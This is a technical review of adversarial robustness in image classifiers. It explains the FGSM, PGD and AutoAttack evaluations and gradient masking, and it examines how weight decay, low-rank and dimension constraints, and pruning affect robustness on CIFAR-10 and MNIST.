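# Regularising weights and representations for adversarial robustness in neural networks

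## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In image recognition, the change is usually too small for a person to notice, but it can make the network label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Researchers described this weakness of deep networks in 2013, and nobody has yet found a way to remove it.

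Many proposed remedies are regularisers, which are constraints or penalties added to training. Ordinary training searches for weights that minimise a loss L, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. With a penalty, training minimises L + λR instead, where R grows with the property the designer wants to discourage and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The most familiar example is weight decay, where R is the sum of the squared weights. Other regularisers set weights to zero, limit how far a layer can stretch its input, or confine the network's representations to fewer dimensions. It is not obvious that any of these methods makes a network harder to fool. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call earlier research equivocal on whether a network can be both compressible and robust.

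A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix W, then applies a fixed function to each entry of the result. The common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of W are the layer's weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The layer's output is its representation of the input, which varies with the input. A final layer turns the last representation into one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A designer can constrain the weights directly, or constrain the representations and let training find weights that produce them.

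### Budgets and accuracy

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to these numbers, and the perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ in a stated norm.

The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the size of its largest entry. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 numbers by up to about 0.031. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The usual CIFAR-10 budget in this norm is 0.5, which allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. An attacker who uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on every number produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, so the ℓ∞ test is in that sense harsher, and results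 under the two norms are not interchangeable.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget leads to a wrong answer. Nobody can search every perturbation in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so researchers run attacks and count the images still classified correctly. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so this measurement is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure.

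### How the attacks work

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input, which tells how the loss would change if each pixel value rose a little. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack. The loss would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and with 3,072 entries, many negligible increases can add up to a large increase in the loss.

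The loss is not a straight line, so the gradient at the starting image may mislead a few steps away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles this by taking small steps and looking again. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient there. Every pixel value then moves by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a value has drifted more than ε from the original, the attacker pulls it back to the limit; this is the projection. The cycle then repeats:

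xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ)) )

where Π stands for the projection. A typical setting is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

Both are white-box attacks because they use the target network's gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on another network and applies it to the target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tried all of these attacks on a single CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack at 8/255.

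| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row, but its apparent robustness ranges from 86% down to 46% depending on the attacker and the method, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named.

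PGD can also overestimate robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many overestimates to the fixed step size, which the attacker has to guess, and to cross-entropy, the usual loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is almost certain of the correct class. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes no prediction, but it can make the computed gradient vanish, leaving PGD without a direction to step in. Croce and Hein found a published defence with this problem, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD's estimate far more accurate. A regularisation penalty that happens to enlarge the logits could therefore raise measured robustness without changing any decision.

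Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and halve it when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that is a ratio of differences between logits, so rescaling the logits has no effect. The third attack, FAB, is also a white-box method. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It queries the network up to 5,000 times per image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

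Accuracy under PGD can still be almost nine points higher than under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% for one training method under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at a perturbation size of 8/255. A five-point gain under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a regulariser improves robustness.

### Gradient masking

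A defence masks its gradients when they stop being a useful guide to nearby adversarial examples, so gradient-based attacks fail to find examples that still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

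Their paper lists behaviour that should make a reader suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A transfer attack, or another attack without access to the gradients, does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Accuracy barely falls as the budget grows.
- Some accuracy survives even when the budget is unlimited.

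The last sign is the easiest to check. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey. Mądry and colleagues made this point about an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a small convolutional network kept 16% accuracy against an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255, where accuracy should be zero. Passing all five checks does not prove robustness, since Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

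Later evaluations reuse two techniques from their paper. If one component of the network has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the network forward unchanged but replaces that component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. An attack designed for a particular defence in this way is called adaptive.

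Adaptive attacks can expose weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy copies of the image. The defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the rule for combining predictions with a simple average, attacked the modified network, and transferred the results to the real one, which cut accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness and further tuning cut it to about 11%. As in the list above, a transfer attack beat a white-box attack. A measured accuracy is an upper bound only if the attack stays within its budget, and an earlier version of this evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times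 too large.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The defence that has held up is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the set of all weights, y is the correct label of image x, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the worst permitted perturbation of each image, and the designer solves the outer minimisation to find weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

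The attack used in training must be strong. At a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples learned to classify those examples but had no resistance to PGD. They also found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every input, although the same networks learned well from ordinary images. Robustness seems to require more capacity than accuracy does, which is a reason to be cautious about any regulariser that reduces capacity.

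RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on each listed network and also records the lowest accuracy that any adaptive attack has reached. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best current robust accuracy is about 74 or 75%. RobustBench lists an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, and its top entry has 93.68% and 73.71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced that top network, which was trained adversarially on 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, also from adversarial training on synthetic images.

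*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) shows why the leaderboard keeps two columns. It took Bartoldson's network and added an operation that removes small variations in the activations around their mean. The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent record and about 1.5 percentage points above the original network. An adaptive attack then reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

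Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues put a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of an ordinary step. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and found the robust ones 7.59 points less accurate on average. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy at this perturbation budget will level off near 90%. In a small study, they estimated that people do about as well, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

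*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that every competitive entry on RobustBench relies on adversarial training. A regulariser used alone should therefore be compared with both an ordinary network, which has 0% robust accuracy, and a good adversarially trained one, which reaches 70-odd per cent. If the regulariser is added to adversarial training, the fair comparison is the same training without it.

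### What a matrix does to a perturbation

Constraints on weights mostly restrict a few numbers that describe a matrix. The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), for example, maps the small perturbation (0.1, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3), which is three times as long, and leaves (0.1, −0.1) unchanged. It stretches perturbations in every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3.

These two stretching factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values of W. In general, a matrix turns a circle (or a sphere, in more dimensions) into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The other quantities follow from them:

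- The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, here 2. The matrix with every entry equal to 1.5 has singular values 3 and 0, so its rank is 1, and it wipes out the direction (1, −1) altogether.
- The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3. No perturbation can grow by more than this factor in ℓ2 length.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √10, or about 3.16. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, √(9 + 1).
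- The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, here 3. At a condition number of 1 the matrix stretches every direction it keeps by the same amount.

Doubling every weight in a layer doubles its spectral and Frobenius norms but doesn't change its rank, condition number or stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm). A penalty on the norms therefore limits how much the layer can amplify a perturbation. A penalty on rank or condition number controls how that amplification is spread over directions but doesn't, on its own, limit the total.

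## What a regulariser can constrain: weights, representations or sensitivity

If a network trained with a penalty on some property of its weights turns out to be harder to fool, the cause may be something other than that property, because the penalty changes the whole course of training. The penalised quantity, which the designer writes into the loss, may therefore differ from the operative quantity, through which the method changes robustness.

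Weight decay is usually said to keep a network simple by keeping its weights small. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to zero mean and unit standard deviation over a batch of images. Halving all the weights just before this step therefore does not change the function the network computes, so a penalty on their size should do nothing. Yet *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that weight decay raised the clean accuracy of a 32-layer network with batch normalisation from 73.6% to 77.7% on CIFAR-100, a harder, 100-class relative of CIFAR-10.

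To find the cause, they trained a network without weight decay and, after every pass through the data, rescaled each layer's weights to match their size in a network trained with weight decay. The rescaling itself did not change the network's predictions, but training with it produced almost all of the gain. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and a gradient step turns a short weight vector through a larger angle than a long one, so weight decay had been acting as a higher learning rate. With K-FAC, an optimiser that uses information about the curvature of the loss, weight decay instead made the outputs less sensitive to the inputs. These experiments measured clean accuracy, but robustness experiments could be misread in the same way.

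### Three targets

A penalty on the weights depends only on the entries of the weight matrices, so computing it requires no images. A penalty on the representations does require a batch of images, because it measures some property of the vectors the network computes from them, such as how many dimensions those vectors occupy. A regulariser can also constrain the sensitivity of the output to the input. The Jacobian J(x) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixel values, with one row per logit and one column per pixel value, and a small perturbation δ changes the logits by about J(x)δ.

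Training can only change the weights, whatever the target. The low-rank penalty that Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, for instance, measures a layer's activations but acts by sending gradients back to the weights that produce them. Sensitivity depends on the weights too. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer,

J(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden unit that is active at x and a 0 for every other unit. The same weights can thus make the network sensitive at one image and insensitive at another.

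Low sensitivity is not enough for robustness, because the margin matters as well. As long as the same units stay active, the margin m changes linearly with the input, and the ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary is

distance = m(x) / ‖∇ₓm(x)‖₂

For an ℓ∞ budget, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A regulariser that only rescales the logits leaves the distance unchanged, because it multiplies the margin and the sensitivity by the same factor. A method has to increase this distance to make the network harder to fool, whatever it penalises.

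### What one constraint implies for another

If a layer's matrix W has rank r, its outputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace for every input. The ReLU that follows can make them span more than r dimensions. For example, a layer that maps a number t to (t, −t) has all its outputs on one line. After the ReLU, positive values of t give (t, 0) and negative values give (0, |t|), so the outputs lie on two different axes.

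Low-dimensional representations do not require low-rank weights either. The identity matrix, for example, has full rank but leaves low-dimensional inputs unchanged. In ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 with no constraint on rank, Sanyal and colleagues found that the last layer, which had 512 or 2,048 units, had an effective rank of only about ten. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the features falls sharply during ordinary training, and falls further in networks with more parameters. Dimension can evidently fall without removing weights, and removing them could even hinder the reduction.

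Sanyal and colleagues also tried a layer whose weights had a fixed maximum rank, in the same place as their penalty. This bottleneck made the network no more robust than an ordinary one, though the penalty seemed to help. They attribute this to the bottleneck blocking useful gradients early in training. If they are right, two methods with the same limit on dimension can differ in robustness because of how they influence the weights. That complicates their claim that reducing the dimension of representations is much more effective than constraining parameters.

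A penalty on weights can even favour fewer dimensions at the price of more sensitivity. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, considers the smallest sum of squared weights with which an L-layer network can compute a given function. For a network without ReLUs that computes a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, this sum is

L · (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …)

Suppose one matrix leaves two directions unchanged (singular values 1 and 1), and another removes the second direction and stretches the first a hundredfold (singular values 100 and 0). In a two-layer network, the weight decay penalty is 4 for the first matrix and 200 for the second. In a 20-layer network, it is 40 for the first and about 32 for the second, so weight decay favours the second matrix, which keeps only one dimension and is a hundred times as sensitive. In practice, the network must also fit the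 training data, which limits this choice. Jacot derives a similar split for deep ReLU networks, where the leading term of the penalty acts like a rank and does not control how steep the function is, while a smaller second term limits the Jacobian.

A network's predictions can also stay stable while its representations move a long way, because the movement may be in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained three normally and the others adversarially, each with one of three single-step attacks. The networks trained on one of these, an ℓ∞ attack, lost the least accuracy when each network was tested against its own training attack, yet their representations moved the most under attack.

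Much of that contradiction comes from unequal attacks. At the same nominal budget, the fast gradient sign method lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 points, while the ℓ∞ attack lowered it by only 5.5, because the ℓ∞ attack moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full budget. When all the networks faced the fast gradient sign method at the largest budget, they ranked in the same order by accuracy and by stability, but the proportions still differed. Training on the ℓ∞ attack reduced the movement of the representations by 28% and the loss of accuracy by 16%, while training on the fast gradient sign method reduced them by 50% and 62%, respectively. Stronger, iterative attacks might change these figures.

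### Measuring dimension

Researchers use several measures of effective dimension, which can give very different values for the same set of vectors. Most start from the covariance matrix of the representations. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions.

- The variance ratio is the share of the total variance in the first r directions, (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / Σλᵢ. To turn it into a dimension, one picks a threshold such as 90% and counts the directions needed to reach it.
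- The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². If K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is K. As Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, one more tiny eigenvalue barely changes it, whereas the rank jumps by one.
- The entropy-based effective rank divides each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares pᵢ, then takes exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that it is never below the participation ratio.

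If two directions have variances 9 and 1, the first carries 90% of the variance, so one dimension is enough to reach a 90% threshold and two are needed for 95%. The participation ratio is 1.22 and the effective rank is 1.38. Some researchers compute the shares from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances when the data are centred. This raises the effective rank to 1.75. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) uses both versions, so the name of a measure may not identify which version a paper reports.

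*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates intrinsic dimension from nearest-neighbour distances. The method divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the points fill a d-dimensional region evenly at that scale, the chance that this ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line, but only about 1.07 in ten dimensions. The method finds the d that best fits the observed ratios. For 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet in three-dimensional space, it estimated a dimension of 2.01.

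The measures can differ widely when a representation follows a curve. Suppose a representation depends on a single angle t and has ten coordinates: cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, and so on up to cos 5t and sin 5t. As t goes round once, the representation traces a closed curve. If t is drawn uniformly at random from the full circle, all ten coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

| Measure | Straight line | Flat circle | Curve through ten dimensions |
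|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for 90% of the variance | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour dimension (large sample) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish the number of variables needed to describe the data from the number of linear directions the data span. These numbers can also differ in trained networks. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, found networks whose last-layer representations formed a curved line inside a plane.

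Neither kind of number limits sensitivity. The circle and the ten-dimensional curve both have intrinsic dimension 1, but the same small change in t moves the representation √55 (about 7.4) times as far on the curve as on the circle.

Measures based on variance can also miss directions in which the data vary relatively little, even though an attacker can use them. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning* (2023) notes that stretching one coordinate of a data set enough makes the whole set look one-dimensional. If the points fill a square and one side is stretched tenfold, the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.02, though the points still vary in two directions. The same effect probably explains why Salvatore and colleagues found a participation ratio of about 10 but a nearest-neighbour dimension of about 20 for images of single CIFAR-10 classes.

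The nearest-neighbour measure also has faults. Facco and colleagues show that in a dense enough sample, neighbours lie so close together that the method counts the dimensions of the noise. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) spaced points evenly along a helix, and the estimate diverged because the first and second neighbours were equally far away. An estimator based on the shortest tree connecting all the points correctly gave 1. In recurrent networks that classify text, a 95% variance threshold and the participation ratio matched theoretical predictions better than the more elaborate measures did (*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, 2020).

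Sample size matters too. Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate of the participation ratio from P inputs and Q units follows roughly

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

With 100 images and 512 units, a true dimension of 100 would be estimated at about 46. Dimensions from two papers are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same measure on similar samples.

Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of the set of input images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, this dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, with a participation ratio of about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones. These figures cannot be compared directly with the dimension of a layer's activations, which are a different kind of object. Nobody had trained the networks to lower the dimension, so we cannot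 infer from the correlation whether a penalty on representations would make a network robust.

### Which directions the network keeps

Two networks can have representations of the same dimension but differ in robustness. Suppose the input is (1, 0.1) for one class and (−1, −0.1) for the other, and each network keeps only one coordinate and classifies by its sign. Both representations are one-dimensional, but an attacker needs to move the input by only 0.1 to reach the decision boundary if the network keeps the second coordinate, compared with 1 if it keeps the first.

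If the first network multiplied its coordinate by ten, both networks would represent the two inputs as 1 and −1, and no measurement of those representations could distinguish the networks. The first network would still be fragile, with a distance of 0.1. Its weight and sensitivity would both be 10, compared with 1 for the other network, so in this case a penalty on either would favour the robust network, but a penalty on dimension would not.

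A third network keeps both coordinates but classifies using only the first. If the inputs scatter a little around the two points, its representation is two-dimensional, yet the distance to the boundary is still about 1 because the second coordinate does not affect the decision. Reducing dimension can help if it removes a direction like the second coordinate from the decision. Keeping only the direction of greatest variance would do this here, because that direction runs through the two points and gives a distance of 1.005. Robustness therefore depends on which directions the network keeps and how it uses them, as well as on how many it keeps.

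The training data may not vary in some of the dangerous directions. Suppose we add a third coordinate that is 0 for every training input, and a network classifies by the sign of x₁ + 5x₃. Its representations of the training inputs are the same as if it used x₁ alone, but the distance to the boundary is now 1/√26, or about 0.2. Ordinary training leaves the weight of 5 at its initial value, because the gradient for that weight is proportional to x₃ and so is always zero.

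Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a general version of this for networks in which only the first layer is trained. If the data leave ℓ of the d input dimensions unused, and k of the m hidden units are active, then with high probability the gradient in the unused directions has length at least √(kℓ / 2md). This lower bound increases as the dimension of the data decreases. When ℓ is large enough compared with the number of hidden units, they also prove that a small perturbation in the unused directions changes the network's decision, and that the same perturbation does so for many inputs.

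Real images fit the assumption only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions carry 90% of the variance, and the rest carry the other 10%. Melamed and colleagues show that starting with smaller weights, or penalising the squared weights strongly enough, makes the network more robust in the unused directions. In the three-coordinate example, weight decay would shrink the third weight from 5 towards zero. Adversarial training could also reduce it, because the attacked inputs have a nonzero third coordinate, which gives the weight a gradient.

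## Pruning networks trained on ordinary data

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero and keeps them there. Engineers mostly do it to save memory and computation, since a well-trained network can often lose 90% of its weights with no drop in clean accuracy. A pruning method scores every weight and removes those with the lowest scores. In magnitude pruning, the score is the weight's absolute value. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) points out that this score takes no account of robustness. Magnitude pruning works best in rounds, each of which removes a share of the weights and then trains the rest until accuracy recovers.

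Before training, pruning at initialisation selects which weights to remove. Their sizes are still random then, so SNIP, a well-known method, uses a batch of images to estimate how much removing each weight would change the loss. A related approach trains and prunes a full network, then returns the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trains them again.

Structured pruning removes larger pieces of the network, such as filters. Filters are the small blocks of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image, and each one produces one channel of the output. Deleting a filter deletes its channel and leaves a smaller network that runs faster on ordinary hardware, whereas zeroing scattered individual weights leaves the matrices the same size. Some designs also allow whole layers to be deleted.

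### Why fewer weights might help

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, argue that networks with far more weights than they need are easy to fool, and that pruning should make them harder to fool because it reduces capacity and overfitting. The experiments by Mądry and colleagues are evidence against this, because their small networks had the most trouble with adversarial training. Jordao and Pedrini's own measurements also give the argument little support. If pruning worked by reducing overfitting, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack should rise together, but the correlation between them never exceeded 0.31 over successive rounds of pruning.

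Pruning could also improve robustness by removing some of the paths along which a perturbation reaches a logit. Each path passes through one weight per layer, and the derivative of the logit with respect to a pixel value is the sum, over active paths, of the product of the weights on each path. Deleting a weight deletes every path through it. However, paths can cancel. If one contributes 3 and another −2, the derivative is 1, and deleting the weaker path raises it to 3.

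Pruning can also raise the spectral norm of a whole matrix. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches every vector by √2 (about 1.41). Setting the −1 to zero raises the spectral norm to 1.62.

This example contradicts the title of *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, a paper on networks that control simulated robots. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) prove in it that zeroing weights never raises a certain upper bound on the network's sensitivity. The bound uses quantities such as the Frobenius norm, which depend only on the absolute values of the weights and so ignore cancellation. For the matrix above, the bound falls from 2 to 1.73 while the true maximum stretch rises. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and that training after pruning can enlarge the remaining weights. Even a real fall in sensitivity would help only if the margin fell by a smaller proportion.

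### The sparsity threshold

The case for pruning is clearest for a linear classifier, which labels an image x by the sign of wᵀx. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the correct score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, derive the consequences for two equally common classes:

average ℓ2 distance to the boundary = (t/2) · wᵀ(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

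accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack ≤ (t/2) · wᵀ(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

Here t is the clean accuracy in each class, μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the correctly classified images in the two classes, and a misclassified image is assigned distance zero. Many small weights add a lot to ‖w‖₁ but little to ‖w‖₂, so sparsity should help against ℓ∞ attacks but give no particular benefit against ℓ2 attacks.

Suppose one pixel is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, each of another 99 pixels is 0.05 for the first and −0.05 for the second, and the weight vector w has a weight of 1 on the first pixel and 0.05 on each of the others. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.21. Pruning the 99 small weights raises it to 1, because the attacker can no longer add up 99 small effects. The ℓ2 distance falls from 1.12 to 1, because those pixels carried some information about the class.

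Guo and colleagues found this pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Pruned classifiers did better against ℓ∞ attacks, but the average ℓ2 distance between the digits 1 and 7 fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after one round of pruning.

Their theorem for ReLU networks is much weaker. It assumes that pruning removes weights independently at random and shows that an upper bound on the expected local Lipschitz constant falls as sparsity rises. In the proof, this reduction comes entirely from the chance that every unit in the last hidden layer is inactive. When that happens, the layer passes on neither the perturbation nor any information about the image. The bound also keeps falling all the way to full sparsity, so it predicts no threshold. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, complained that the bounds did not appear in the experimental results and that the sudden drop in robustness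 at high sparsity was confusing.

The experiments show such a drop. Guo and colleagues pruned two small networks on MNIST and two deeper ones on CIFAR-10, the latter starting at about 93% clean accuracy. In each round they removed a third of the remaining weights and retrained. They attacked the networks with the one-step ℓ∞ method at a budget of 0.1 and with DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack that repeatedly steps towards an approximation of the nearest decision boundary. Robustness to both attacks rose with sparsity, then fell sharply, and the fall could begin before clean accuracy suffered. They also tested two MNIST networks that Guo and others had pruned very heavily in earlier work.

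| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under one-step attack | Average ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| Fully connected | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| Convolutional | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| Convolutional | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The fully connected network had passed the threshold for one attack but not the other, so the safe level of sparsity depends on the attack. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019) puts the risky range in these experiments at under 5% of weights remaining, which is at best a rough guide.

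Constraining the representations produced the same rise and fall. Guo and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute activations, which makes more units inactive. When the share of inactive units feeding the last layer of the fully connected network rose from 45% to 76%, accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9%. With 95% of these units inactive, it fell to 21.0%, although clean accuracy stayed near 98% throughout.

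The ℓ∞ evidence is poor by present standards because both ℓ∞ attacks took only one gradient step. The ℓ2 tests also included the stronger Carlini–Wagner optimisation attack, but they measured average distances, which can rise even if many images remain easy to attack. At about the same time, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, where pruned networks kept their clean accuracy but were more vulnerable. In their review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) report that neither the pruned nor the unpruned networks in that study could withstand PGD without adversarial training. They also note that the two studies reporting a benefit from pruning alone, by Guo's group and by Jordao and Pedrini, retrained after pruning and did not test against PGD.

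### Removing filters and layers

Jordao and Pedrini removed filters, layers or both from networks trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained them on clean images. They used only one gradient-based attack, the one-step method at 8/255. Removing 10% of the filters from a 56-layer residual network raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and accuracy under this attack from 21.6% to 25.3%. Removing layers instead raised accuracy under attack by 3.2 points, but removing both raised it by only 0.4. Filter pruning raised the robustness of MobileNetV2, a compact network, by 0.6 points and lowered that of VGG16, an older convolutional design, by 2.2 points.

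These differences are hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary training choices. When Jordao and Pedrini trained the pruned 56-layer network from scratch with new random weights, the gain was 3.6 points for one training length and 1.6 for another. They also deleted single filters without retraining. For about 80% of the filters, deletion raised accuracy under attack by at least some amount while lowering clean accuracy by no more than one point. This is probably because accuracy under a one-step attack shifts a little whenever the network changes, since it seems unlikely that four-fifths of the filters each make the network more vulnerable.

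Pruning does not remove most of the adversarial examples either. When Jordao and Pedrini transferred adversarial images between the pruned and unpruned versions of the 56-layer network, accuracy was about 33%. An attacker who did not know about the pruning would still succeed about two times in three.

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, ran a much broader comparison. They tested nine methods, which removed single weights, kernels (two-dimensional slices of filters) or whole filters, choosing either the smallest across the network, the smallest within each layer, or a random selection. In each round they halved the number of remaining weights and retrained, up to 64-fold compression. They trained everything five times. The results below are for an 18-layer residual network on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, with magnitude pruning of single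 weights across the whole network and a 40-step PGD attack.

| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.5/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% | 55.2% | 34.8% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 56.9% | 37.7% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 56.3% | 34.7% |
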